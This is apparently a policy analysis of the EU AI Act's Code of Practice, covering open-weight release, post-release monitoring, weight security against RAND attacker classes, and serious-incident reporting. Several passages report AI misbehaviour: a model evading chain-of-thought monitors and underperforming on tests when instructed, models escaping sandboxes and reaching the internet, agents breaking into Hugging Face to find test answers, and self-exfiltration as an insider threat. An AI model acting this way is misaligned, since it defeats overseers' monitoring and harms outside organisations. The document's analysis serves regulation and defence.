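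The duty to keep risks acceptable still applies, so the company has to do more of the safety work before publication. The safest approach is to assume that attackers will remove every safeguard they can, and to assess the risk of the model without those safeguards. Testers would fine-tune the model as a capable attacker might and use the resulting score to set the risk tier. Tern would fail this assessment because its risk is acceptable only with filters.

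The safety margin should also be wider for open models, because their providers have to allow for better scaffolding and cheaper fine-tuning methods that haven't been invented yet. A company that hosts its model can respond when such improvements appear.

The provider still has several useful options:

- It can filter the training data. This probably lasts longer than refusal training, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge, not just undo its reluctance to share it. A determined expert may still manage to do so.
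- It can offer the model through its own service first and publish the weights later, if monitoring finds no serious misuse. The Code gives this as an example of staged access.
- It can publish a less capable version and keep the most capable one behind its service.
- It can supply filters and other safety tools for companies that build products on the model. These protect the customers of responsible companies but don't stop criminals.
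- It can restrict harmful uses in the licence, which gives it grounds to act against a business that breaks the terms. A criminal will ignore them.

Publishing the weights also lets researchers study the model directly and lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines, benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match. Under the Code, these benefits do not justify an unacceptable risk.

### What companies monitor

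Measure 3.5 requires companies to keep gathering information about a model's abilities, behaviour and effects after release. They use it to check whether the risk is still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs updating. If a company runs its own products on the model, such as a chatbot, it must monitor the model there too. The Code gives eleven examples of methods, which draw on three kinds of source:

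| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Users, researchers and affected groups | Feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, rewards for finding flaws (bug bounties), community tests, regular discussions, support for independent studies |
| Public material | Software repositories, known malware, forums and social media |
| The company's own service and records | Privacy-preserving logs, breaches of the rules for use and resulting incidents, chains of thought that outsiders cannot see |

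The provider of an open model can use nearly everything in the first two rows but learns little from the third unless it also hosts the model.

A company may have to reconsider its decision to release a model because of what it finds through monitoring. Suppose a researcher claims a bug bounty for a prompt that always gets past Tern's filters, and the company finds the same prompt on a criminal forum. In estimating the risk, the company had assumed that the filters would stop about two-thirds of the groups. If every group has the prompt, the expected number of attacks returns to one every ten years, twice the company's limit. The company has to restrict Tern or repair the filters, then reassess the risk. It also has to update the Model Report, because its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold.

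Other grounds for an update include new tools, further training, a material change in how people use the model, and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. If the company's own change undermines the earlier justification, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If the problem comes from outside, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update. The Code doesn't specify how many days that is, so the AI Office may have to argue about what was reasonable while the model is still in use.

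This continuing duty partly addresses a criticism by Gardhouse and colleagues. They argue that the AI Act tacitly treats a model's risks as fairly stable after release, which is a poor assumption for agents that plan, adapt and use outside tools. The Code requires companies to watch for changes in risk. But a model provider may know little about the tools another company connects to its model, and may learn of a dangerous combination only after something goes wrong.

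### Monitoring the model's own actions

Astra's safeguards also have to stop harmful actions that no user requested. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools. Classifiers read the model's chain of thought and actions, and can stop a task that seems unauthorised. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may then review the action and continue, but when a program calls the model through OpenAI's API, the task ends.

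Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the chain of thought revealing what the model is doing, and OpenAI found that Astra's reveals less than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It notes that most of the evidence comes from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

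OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, but its reasoning is harder to monitor, so some of the difference could come from misbehaviour that went unnoticed. A company that relies on this kind of monitoring has to account for this under Appendix 3.3, which requires it to consider how the safeguard's effectiveness may change. The Code also gives a less readable chain of thought as an example of what a company should report to the AI Office.

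### The cost to users' privacy

A company can detect someone assembling an attack from harmless-looking parts only if it stores conversations and connects them. OpenAI considers misuse spread over several sessions, accounts and products, and its monitoring now covers more context for high-risk users. Stored conversations can also contain medical questions, business secrets and details about people who never used the service.

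The Code does not override EU data protection law, which allows companies to collect only the personal data they need and requires them to delete it when they no longer need it. The Code's example of logging is "privacy-preserving", but it does not specify how long a company may keep the logs or who may read them. A company that deletes all its logs after a day will miss an attack that someone prepares over a month. If it keeps them all for years, it will have trouble showing that it needs the data, and a thief could steal them.

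False alarms add to the problem. In the earlier example, staff who read every conversation flagged by the biology filter would read about 10,000 harmless ones to find 95 harmful ones. A company can reduce how much staff read by having a second, more precise classifier check the flags first, and by showing staff only the relevant passages. It can also keep metadata, such as the time and type of a request, for longer than the text. Staff can use metadata to detect that one person is running hundreds of accounts, but usually not to tell whether a biology question came from a student or someone planning an attack.

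## Protecting model weights and infrastructure

A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards and avoid monitoring, like someone who downloads an open model. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A takedown request might therefore work against some thieves, but the developer must first learn that a copy exists.

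Theft is also cheap compared with training. The research organisation RAND (2024), whose report on securing model weights the Code cites as guidance, gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Commitment 6 of the European Commission's Code therefore requires enough security to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. The company judges this by the criteria it already uses for other risks. For Tern, the company expects about 0.034 major attacks a year with the filters and 0.1 without them, and its limit is 0.05. If q is the chance that criminals have the weights, and a thief would share them with every group, the company needs:

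0.034 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q ≤ 0.05, so q ≤ 0.24

Suppose the company estimates a 10% chance of theft each year. The chance that someone has stolen the weights is 10% after one year, 19% after two and 27% after three, so Tern exceeds the limit in its third year even if security does not get worse. Withdrawing Tern from sale would not remove this risk. Commitment 6 applies until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

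### The attackers a company must plan for

Each signatory must write a Security Goal that names the attackers its security is meant to withstand. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any others the signatory expects.

The Code defines the outside attacker as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. This attacker already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company.

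This wording comes almost unchanged from RAND, which sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity". Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, reprint the definitions:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
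| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups; insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

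RAND also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. The Code's outside attacker matches OC3, except that the budget is in euros, and OC3 includes insiders too. The lowest Security Goal the Code allows therefore corresponds to SL3.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the Conti ransomware group's campaigns in its tier for operations costing $1 million to $10 million. A company that expects an attack from a criminal group with this much money has to include that group in its security goal.

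An attacker's budget also buys more than it did when RAND wrote its definitions. The same paper cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that models succeed at more cyber tasks when testers let them use more tokens, so an attacker can gain ability by paying for more tokens. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI as of April 2026 made such abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI tools had shown no statistically significant improvement.

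The Code is best read as assuming that the ten professionals have whatever AI tools are available at the time. A company that tested its defences against ten people with 2024 tools would be preparing for a weaker attacker than it will face.

A larger number of capable attackers also means more attempts. RAND describes SL3 as security that can "likely" stop an OC3 operation. If "likely" means a 90% chance of stopping each operation, and ten groups each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

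### Whether the goal must include states

The Code does not require every company to defend against foreign intelligence agencies. But each company must consider the current and expected capabilities of its models when deciding which attackers to expect. A company whose model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems would struggle to argue that no state would want to steal it. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

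SL4, the level that protects against those operations, requires much more than SL3. The company isolates the storage for the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it. It also needs four independent layers of security instead of two, and a security team with experience of state attackers. SL5 adds a completely isolated network for weights that are not in production use and supervision of everyone who enters the site, and it raises the number of independent layers to eight.

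RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at detailed requirements, and cites US government specifications for shielded rooms and for electromagnetic leakage from equipment.

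The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how much security is necessary. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

This gives companies a reason to leave the most capable states out of their security goals, because Measure 6.2 requires a company to meet the goal it sets, and defending against those states may be impossible. But those states may then be able to steal the company's model. An honest compromise would be to name OC4 attackers, state how far present security falls short, and restrict the development of more dangerous models until security catches up.

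### What Appendix 4 requires

Appendix 4 of the Code pairs each security objective with a measure for achieving it. The first group of measures protects the company's ordinary network. It includes strong passwords, multi-factor authentication, a separate guest network, and 802.1x, a standard that requires each device to be authenticated before connecting. The company also needs a "zero trust" design, which checks requests even if they come from inside the network. Email filters, rules for portable drives and regular updates protect against phishing, malware and known software flaws.

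The company must keep a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy of the weights, because an attacker could steal them from one forgotten copy on a badly protected server, however well the other copies are protected. The system must also raise an alert if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device.

The company must encrypt the weights in transit and, as appropriate, in storage, to at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built for that purpose. Because the weights normally have to be readable while the model runs, the company may decrypt them, but only for legitimate use and only into memory that does not retain data.

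An intruder with control of the server might still read that memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model in a protected area of the hardware that even the server's administrator cannot inspect. The hardware also proves to other machines which software it is running. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as an important next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. The Code requires it "as appropriate". Only staff who need access to the data centre may enter it, and the company must regularly inspect the site for unauthorised people and devices.

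#### Interfaces and the speed of copying

Many researchers and programs need to use the weights, but few need to copy them. The Code therefore requires the company to authorise each person and program with access, check those authorisations at least every six months, and review the software for flaws. The company must also let only a small number of people reach the weights without going through a hardened interface. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have authorised access, but others thought such a steep cut was unnecessary or impractical.

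Developers can harden an interface by limiting how much data it can send. This works because weights are far larger than answers. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. If 1,000 people use it at once and each receives 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the answers add up to only 200 kilobytes a second.

| Maximum output | Time to copy 800 GB | Time to copy a version compressed to 200 GB |
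|---|---|---|
| 125 megabytes a second (a one-gigabit connection) | 1.8 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 megabytes a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 200 kilobytes a second | 46 days | 12 days |

At the lowest limit, a thief would have to use the entire connection for weeks, and users would notice when they stopped getting answers. At the highest, the theft could be over before the security team finished investigating the first alert. Real services have many more users and need higher limits, and a patient thief could copy the weights slowly enough to hide the transfer in normal traffic. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work and whether they harm legitimate use.

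#### People and independent checks

The company must run background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to the weights or to the systems that control access. It must also train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and check training data for signs of tampering.

The company must then show that these defences work. The measures include frequent red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, tests of employees' integrity, tools that detect intrusions on all networks and devices, and a team that responds to alerts. The company needs outside security reviews only if its internal expertise is inadequate, and it makes the first judgement about that. RAND is stricter and makes external reviews mandatory from SL2 upwards.

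Overall, Appendix 4 draws on several of RAND's levels:

| Level at which RAND introduces the measure | Examples in Appendix 4 |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Multi-factor authentication; limits on shared accounts and devices |
| SL2 | Tracking of copies of the weights; separate guest network; bug bounties |
| SL3 | 802.1x authentication; hardened interfaces to the weights |
| SL4 | Confidential computing; integrity tests for employees |

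Appendix 4 also leaves out several SL3 measures, including two independent layers of security, decoy systems that expose intruders, and security checks throughout the supply chain. A company that implements everything in the appendix could therefore still fall short of the lowest permitted Security Goal. The appendix is only a minimum under the Code, so the company would have to add whatever else it needs to stop an OC3 attacker. RAND's lists can help it decide what to add, although RAND does not present them as a complete standard.

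#### Copying a model without its weights

Most of the specific protections in Appendix 4 are for weights, but an attacker can copy a model's abilities in other ways, such as stealing the methods used to develop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. An employee can reveal such a method in a short conversation, which limits on data output would not prevent. The Code's general network protections and staff training help protect these methods, but the Code has no equivalent of the strict internal separation of information that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend.

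Another way is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In July 2026, senior US officials accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, and other Chinese companies of doing this with Claude and ChatGPT, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls*. It is unclear how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation. RAND includes distillation in the 38 attack methods it lists, and its SL3 measures include a limit on requests per account. Appendix 4 has no specific measure against distillation.

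### Substitutes and staging

A company may replace any measure in Appendix 4 with another that achieves the same objective. For example, it could keep its encryption keys in a dedicated hardware security module instead of a Trusted Platform Module. It could not replace background checks with a signed promise of good conduct, because the promise would not screen out spies. The company must justify each substitute in its Model Report to the AI Office. It must also describe how its security meets the goal and how far it follows international standards or guidance such as RAND's.

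This flexibility is useful because companies have different systems, and a fixed list would soon be out of date. But the words "as appropriate", which apply to confidential computing, red-teaming, bug bounties and external reviews, give companies a second way to depart from the list. A company could leave out confidential computing by arguing that it is inappropriate for its model, whereas the substitution rule would require an equally effective replacement. The AI Office should ask such a company how else it stops an intruder from reading the weights while the model runs.

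The company may also introduce measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. Early in training, the weights may be of little use to a thief, and full protection would slow research for little benefit. But some measures take years to put in place, while a model can gain dangerous abilities within months. RAND advises companies that need to move up several security levels quickly to start on the slowest measures before they have finished the easier ones. The company can use its forecast of when it will reach its next risk tier to set a target date.

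### Models weaker than an open model

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one, since a criminal would then have little reason to steal it.

"Inferior" is hard to define when models have different strengths. An open model might beat Tern at mathematics and writing but be worse at exploiting software flaws. If the company looked only at average scores, it could leave a more dangerous model unprotected. The Code requires readers to interpret its terms in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, so Tern should qualify only if the open model is better at everything relevant to those risks.

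The Code does not prescribe any tests or safety margin for this comparison. For "similarly safe or safer" models, however, it requires a company to use state-of-the-art benchmarks and allow for measurement errors. A careful company would do both here. It would also have to compare each version separately, since a version without safeguards may perform better on dangerous tasks than the one it sells.

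As open models improve, more models will qualify. Transformer reports that Kimi K3 still lagged behind the leading American models in July 2026 but was a sign that China might be catching up. It also reports that Chinese companies tend to release their models' weights. The newest American models would still need protection, but older ones might soon not need it. If a company stopped protecting an older model, though, a thief might learn techniques from its weights that the company also uses in newer models.

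The exemption can also end during training, because a model that starts out weaker than the best open model may overtake it. From then on the company must provide the security required by Commitment 6, so it needs to have the essential measures ready beforehand.

Article 55 has no such exemption, so a company that relies on the exemption still has a legal duty to provide adequate cybersecurity. That duty may require little if a better model is freely available.

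### The model as an insider

The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies. It covers accidental leaks, sabotage of the training or use of models, and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

A model can cause this kind of harm without hostile intentions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with wide access to a company's software could reveal restricted information to unauthorized employees. An outsider could also tamper with training data so that the model leaks secrets in response to a trigger.

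Background checks and security courses do not restrain a model, so the Code relies on sandboxes, isolated environments meant to stop the model from reaching anything else. But sandboxes are usually software, which has flaws. *Autonomous Threat* (Conger) reports that OpenAI's models found a flaw during a test in July 2026 and used it to reach the internet. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports escapes at both companies. OpenAI responded with stricter controls on its infrastructure, which it acknowledged would slow its research.

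RAND's definition of OC3 covers outside attackers with skill but no access, and insiders with access but much less skill and money. A model that can find unknown software flaws and works inside the company's systems every day may have both skill and access, a combination the definition does not cover. Security that meets SL3 against a disgruntled engineer could therefore fail against the company's own model.

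Limits that do not depend on software alone should hold up better. If hardware restricts the connection to 200 kilobytes a second, a model that escapes its sandbox still needs weeks to copy out 800 gigabytes. RAND introduces hardware limits on output only at SL4, but a company whose models are good at hacking has a strong reason to adopt them earlier. The company can also require a person to approve any transfer of weights, and keep the model from changing the systems that monitor it.

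### What companies have disclosed

Developers publish little about how well they protect their weights. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that companies' security levels were not public. Some researchers still kept weights on their own computers and laptops, the speaker added, but this was expected to become less common. RAND's SL2 requires companies to keep weights only on servers, so a developer that still let researchers do this would fall below even that level.

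Some companies state a security target in their frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer aimed for security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" at each of its thresholds for misuse. The paper criticises this wording as vague and recommends stating the probability of stopping an attack. It also found that the developer needed to set security measures for risks from misaligned models.

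SL2 is designed to stop a lone professional with $10,000. The Code requires protection against ten professionals with $1 million, so a signatory with an SL2 target would have to raise it. A target also does not show what security the company has achieved. Outside reviews would help show this, but the Code requires them only under certain conditions.

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list, so it has to demonstrate adequate cybersecurity in another way.

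The weights of Meta's language model leaked online in March 2023, and in January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak of a model that approached GPT-4's performance. RAND counted these as one known case, "and arguably two", of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

These cases became public because the weights appeared online. A state that stole a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, and RAND found that most advanced attackers remain undiscovered for years. A company with poor monitoring may therefore report no thefts because it hasn't noticed any.

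## Tracking and reporting serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) requires a developer to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". This applies even when the developer first hears from a customer, a newspaper or the police that criminals used its model in an attack. Commitment 9 of the European Commission's Code sets deadlines and lists what the reports must contain.

Under Article 3(49), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction, or another event involving the system, causes one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

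- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An incident can be reportable even if the harm is not a systemic risk, and a single death is enough. A company might therefore have to report a case of hiring discrimination caused by its model as an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, even if it left hiring discrimination out of its risk assessment.

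### Where the signals come from

Companies must consider using data from monitoring their released models, such as logs and user feedback, to find incidents. They must also check outside sources, including police reports, news, social media, research papers and incident databases. The Code requires them to tell users and other companies about any direct channels for reporting incidents to them or to the authorities.

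Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare incident reporting in nine US industries and consider what AI regulators could learn from it. They find that public databases of AI incidents often lack the information needed to prevent a recurrence. Some developers have no channel for reports of harm, and existing forms do not always seem to capture what happened.

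A company may also have deleted or overwritten the relevant logs by the time it hears of an incident. If a developer deletes conversations after seven days and learns of an attack nine days after the criminals last used its model, it can no longer check the model's responses. Under the Code, companies should therefore keep track of information before anything goes wrong.

### What goes into the reports

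Suppose a criminal group uses Tern, the invented model from earlier sections, to break into a payroll company on 20 February. The payroll company hires investigators, who find conversations with Tern on a server the group used. They send these to Tern's developer on 1 March. The developer has to record and report nine items:

| Item | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | 20 to 24 February |
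| 2. Harm and victims | Theft of 40,000 employees' pay and bank records |
| 3. Chain of events | Tern found a flaw in a file-transfer program; the group exploited it and copied the records |
| 4. Model involved | Tern, with the version number |
| 5. Material showing the model's involvement | The investigators' transcripts and matching account logs |
| 6. Company's response | Closed the account; started repairing the filter |
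| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Warn other users of the file-transfer program |
| 8. Root cause analysis, including inputs, outputs and failed safeguards | The group split its request into 11 harmless-looking parts, and the filter checked each part separately |
| 9. Related patterns from monitoring, including near misses | Six other accounts tried the same method, but the filter stopped them |

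The initial report must contain the first seven items. The other two can follow, since a root cause analysis may take weeks. The company only has to report what it knows, but it must state which information is missing. Reports on minor incidents need less detail than reports on severe ones.

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published an official template for reporting serious incidents. Its fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal says one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A company can avoid confusion by stating which type it is submitting.

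### The deadlines

The deadline for the initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 |

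A company has twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, probably because the authorities may still be able to stop an attack from spreading, while the cause of a death often takes longer to establish. If an incident falls into several rows, the company must meet the shortest deadline. Weekends presumably count, because the Code uses "days" here and "business days" elsewhere. The Code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances.

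After the initial report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of that. For the payroll attack, the dates are:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer learns of Tern's involvement |
| 6 March | Initial report due; the developer files it that day |
| 3 April | First update due |
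| 1 May | Second update due |
| 10 May | The developer resolves the incident |
| 9 July | Final report due |

A third update would have been due on 29 May if the incident had still been unresolved.

Closing the group's account in March does not resolve the incident, because the developer must also have taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Here, it would need to fix the filter and reassess the risk that other groups might get past it.

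The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so a company could send short updates for a year without having to file a final report. It would still have to report a finished root cause analysis, because each update must add the required information as it becomes available.

If the same group attacks two more companies in the same way during the reporting period, the developer may cover all three attacks in one series of reports. It must still meet the deadlines for the first attack.

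The developer must keep its documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. It must therefore keep a relevant January log for at least five years after the February attack, and an analysis written in July for at least five years from the analysis's own date.

### When the clock starts

The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. In the payroll case, that was nine days after the break-in. The company must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model contributed to the harm, even without proof. The Code does not put a percentage on this likelihood.

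A company may learn of its model's involvement before it has reason to suspect the model contributed to the harm. Suppose the investigators' first message shows only that the group had used Tern, and the developer discovers on 10 March that Tern found the flaw. The Code, read literally, makes the report due on 6 March, before the developer had grounds to send one.

On a more sensible reading, the reporting period would start on 10 March and the report would be due on 15 March. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, where the period starts once the provider knows of the potential incident and has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one.

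However, a company could gain time by investigating slowly. The AI Office would have to argue that the delay was "undue", or that the company had broken its commitment to provide enough resources for tracking and reporting incidents.

### How much the model has to contribute

Both the Act and the Code cover harm that a model causes indirectly, but neither specifies how remote the connection can be. Tern found the flaw in the file-transfer program, but the group may have used another company's model to write the exploit, and the payroll company may have ignored a security update.

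The safer course is to report the attack and explain that Tern's contribution may have been small. The Code requires an account of the events that directly or indirectly led to the incident, and Tern was part of what happened. That is true even if the attack would have happened without Tern, for example because the group could have found the same flaw in a public database an hour later.

Harm to an individual can be harder to assess. If someone dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, the logs record what the model wrote but not how much it influenced that person. Illness, money problems and other people may also have contributed. The company may have to report within ten days based on a suspicion and correct its account later.

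When an incident may involve an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, the company must also decide within 15 days whether someone has probably broken the law, a question a court might take years to settle. The Code makes reporting doubtful cases easier by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

These judgements will vary between companies. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the same concern about high-risk systems, asking how companies can uniformly assess whether an incident that directly or indirectly involves a system is serious.

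### Stolen weights and other cybersecurity breaches

Article 55 applies to providers of models, but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident in terms of an AI system. This mismatch matters little when someone uses Tern through a chatbot or coding agent, since these products are AI systems. It matters much more when someone steals Tern's weights, because the thief copies a file and no AI system has malfunctioned or caused any of the four harms in the definition.

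On a strict reading, the provider would not have to report the theft until someone had used the stolen model to cause serious harm. By then, the authorities would have lost their best chance to prevent that harm. A broader reading would give the duty more practical effect, since Article 55(1)(c) applies only to model providers. But it would stretch the wording of the definition.

The Code avoids part of this problem by setting a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights. But the Act's list of harms does not include breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority if the two conflict. A signatory could therefore argue that the deadline applies only when a breach also causes one of the four harms.

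That argument is weak for theft of weights, which rarely causes such harm immediately. If signatories could wait for the harm before reporting, the Code's explicit reference to theft would have little purpose. The Code is better read as committing them to report serious breaches even when the Act might not require it. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has a stronger case for relying on the Act's shorter list.

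Some breaches may meet the statutory definition anyway. The payroll attack exposed personal data, which EU law protects as a fundamental right. But the theft alone does not prove that anyone infringed a data-protection obligation, because a skilled attacker can steal data even from a company that took adequate precautions.

The definition also matters for incidents during testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

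In September 2025, the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73, the separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. The guidance expressly excludes Article 55, but both duties use the definition in Article 3(49), so it can still help companies interpret terms such as "serious harm to property". According to Taylor Wessing, the draft considers whether property damage is permanent and refers to EU directives that presume irreversible or long-lasting harm to ecosystems. The draft does not settle when a model provider must report stolen weights.

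### When another company has the evidence

A bank might build a customer-service agent on Tern and give it access to payment software. If the agent sends money to the wrong accounts, the bank can see the customers' conversations, the payments and the losses. Tern's developer may see only the requests the bank's software sent to the model. If the bank runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer may see nothing.

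Customers would probably complain to the bank first. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had reported problems with products had contacted the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency.

The Code requires Tern's developer to tell the bank about direct reporting channels, if they exist, but does not require a contract obliging the bank to use them. It recognises that companies may need agreements to share information about risks. The developer could contractually require the bank to report serious incidents promptly and preserve the relevant logs. This would work better than asking for evidence after an incident, when the bank's lawyers may be reluctant to release it.

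Collecting reports from several sources can also fill in missing details. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the US database and added information to another 7% submitted by others. A bank's payment records could supplement the developer's model logs in the same way.

The bank may also have to report the incident, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, incidents with AI systems in financial services require an additional report under the AI Act only if they involve fundamental rights. That exception applies to the rules for high-risk systems, so Tern's developer must still comply with Article 55. Two authorities could therefore receive conflicting accounts of the same incident.

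If the bank believes Tern's developer has failed to report a serious incident, it can complain to the European Commission under Article 89(2). Complaints give the AI Office another way to learn of incidents, although a bank that depends on Tern may hesitate to complain.

### Near misses

A near miss is when a serious incident could have occurred but did not. For example, Tern might find the flaw in the file-transfer program, but the developer closes the group's account before anyone can exploit the flaw.

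A near miss may require the developer to review its Framework and update the Model Report, but the Code sets no deadline for reporting one. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the AI Act does not mention near misses. In incident reports, they appear only under the ninth item, as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. The AI Office might therefore only learn about the six accounts that failed to get past Tern's filter because another group succeeded.

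This loses useful information, because near misses are usually much more common than accidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. At that ratio, a developer with one serious incident a year would have about 25 near misses a month. The ratio for AI could be very different, but even a much lower one would give the AI Office more chances to find a weakness before anyone was hurt.

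Separate reports on every near miss could overwhelm the AI Office, and a regular summary of their number, types and causes would be more manageable. Companies can also disclose such events voluntarily. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing misaligned model behaviour.

### Learning from incidents and punishing companies

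In the United States, pilots and other aviation workers can report hazards and mistakes to a separate system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it and removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

Under Article 55, companies report serious incidents to the AI Office, which can also enforce the law against them. The Code says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not give companies immunity. act legal compares this principle with the treatment of EU data-breach notifications, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems successfully combine learning with accountability, because people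 may withhold voluntary reports if they fear a fine.

A separate voluntary system for AI might not attract more reports. When the US rail regulator copied the aviation system, only 23 of 800 railway companies joined. AI developers might be equally reluctant, because a detailed report could reveal valuable information about their models to competitors.

Mandatory reports therefore still matter, and cybersecurity provides some evidence that they can change companies' behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research finding that requiring companies to report data breaches to US state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, which may be because it encouraged companies to improve their security.

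The same research shows why the definition matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report them even when the thief had also stolen the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. The AI Office could reduce a similar risk under the Code by stating that signatories must report stolen weights within five days, even if nobody has used them to cause harm.

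## The 2026 test incidents and the dispute over models not yet released

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took over a German website. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organisations. The two break-ins happened during tests and involved at least one unreleased model. Regulators and lawyers therefore had to ask whether Article 55 applies to a model that is still under development.

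### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, they reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems, looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

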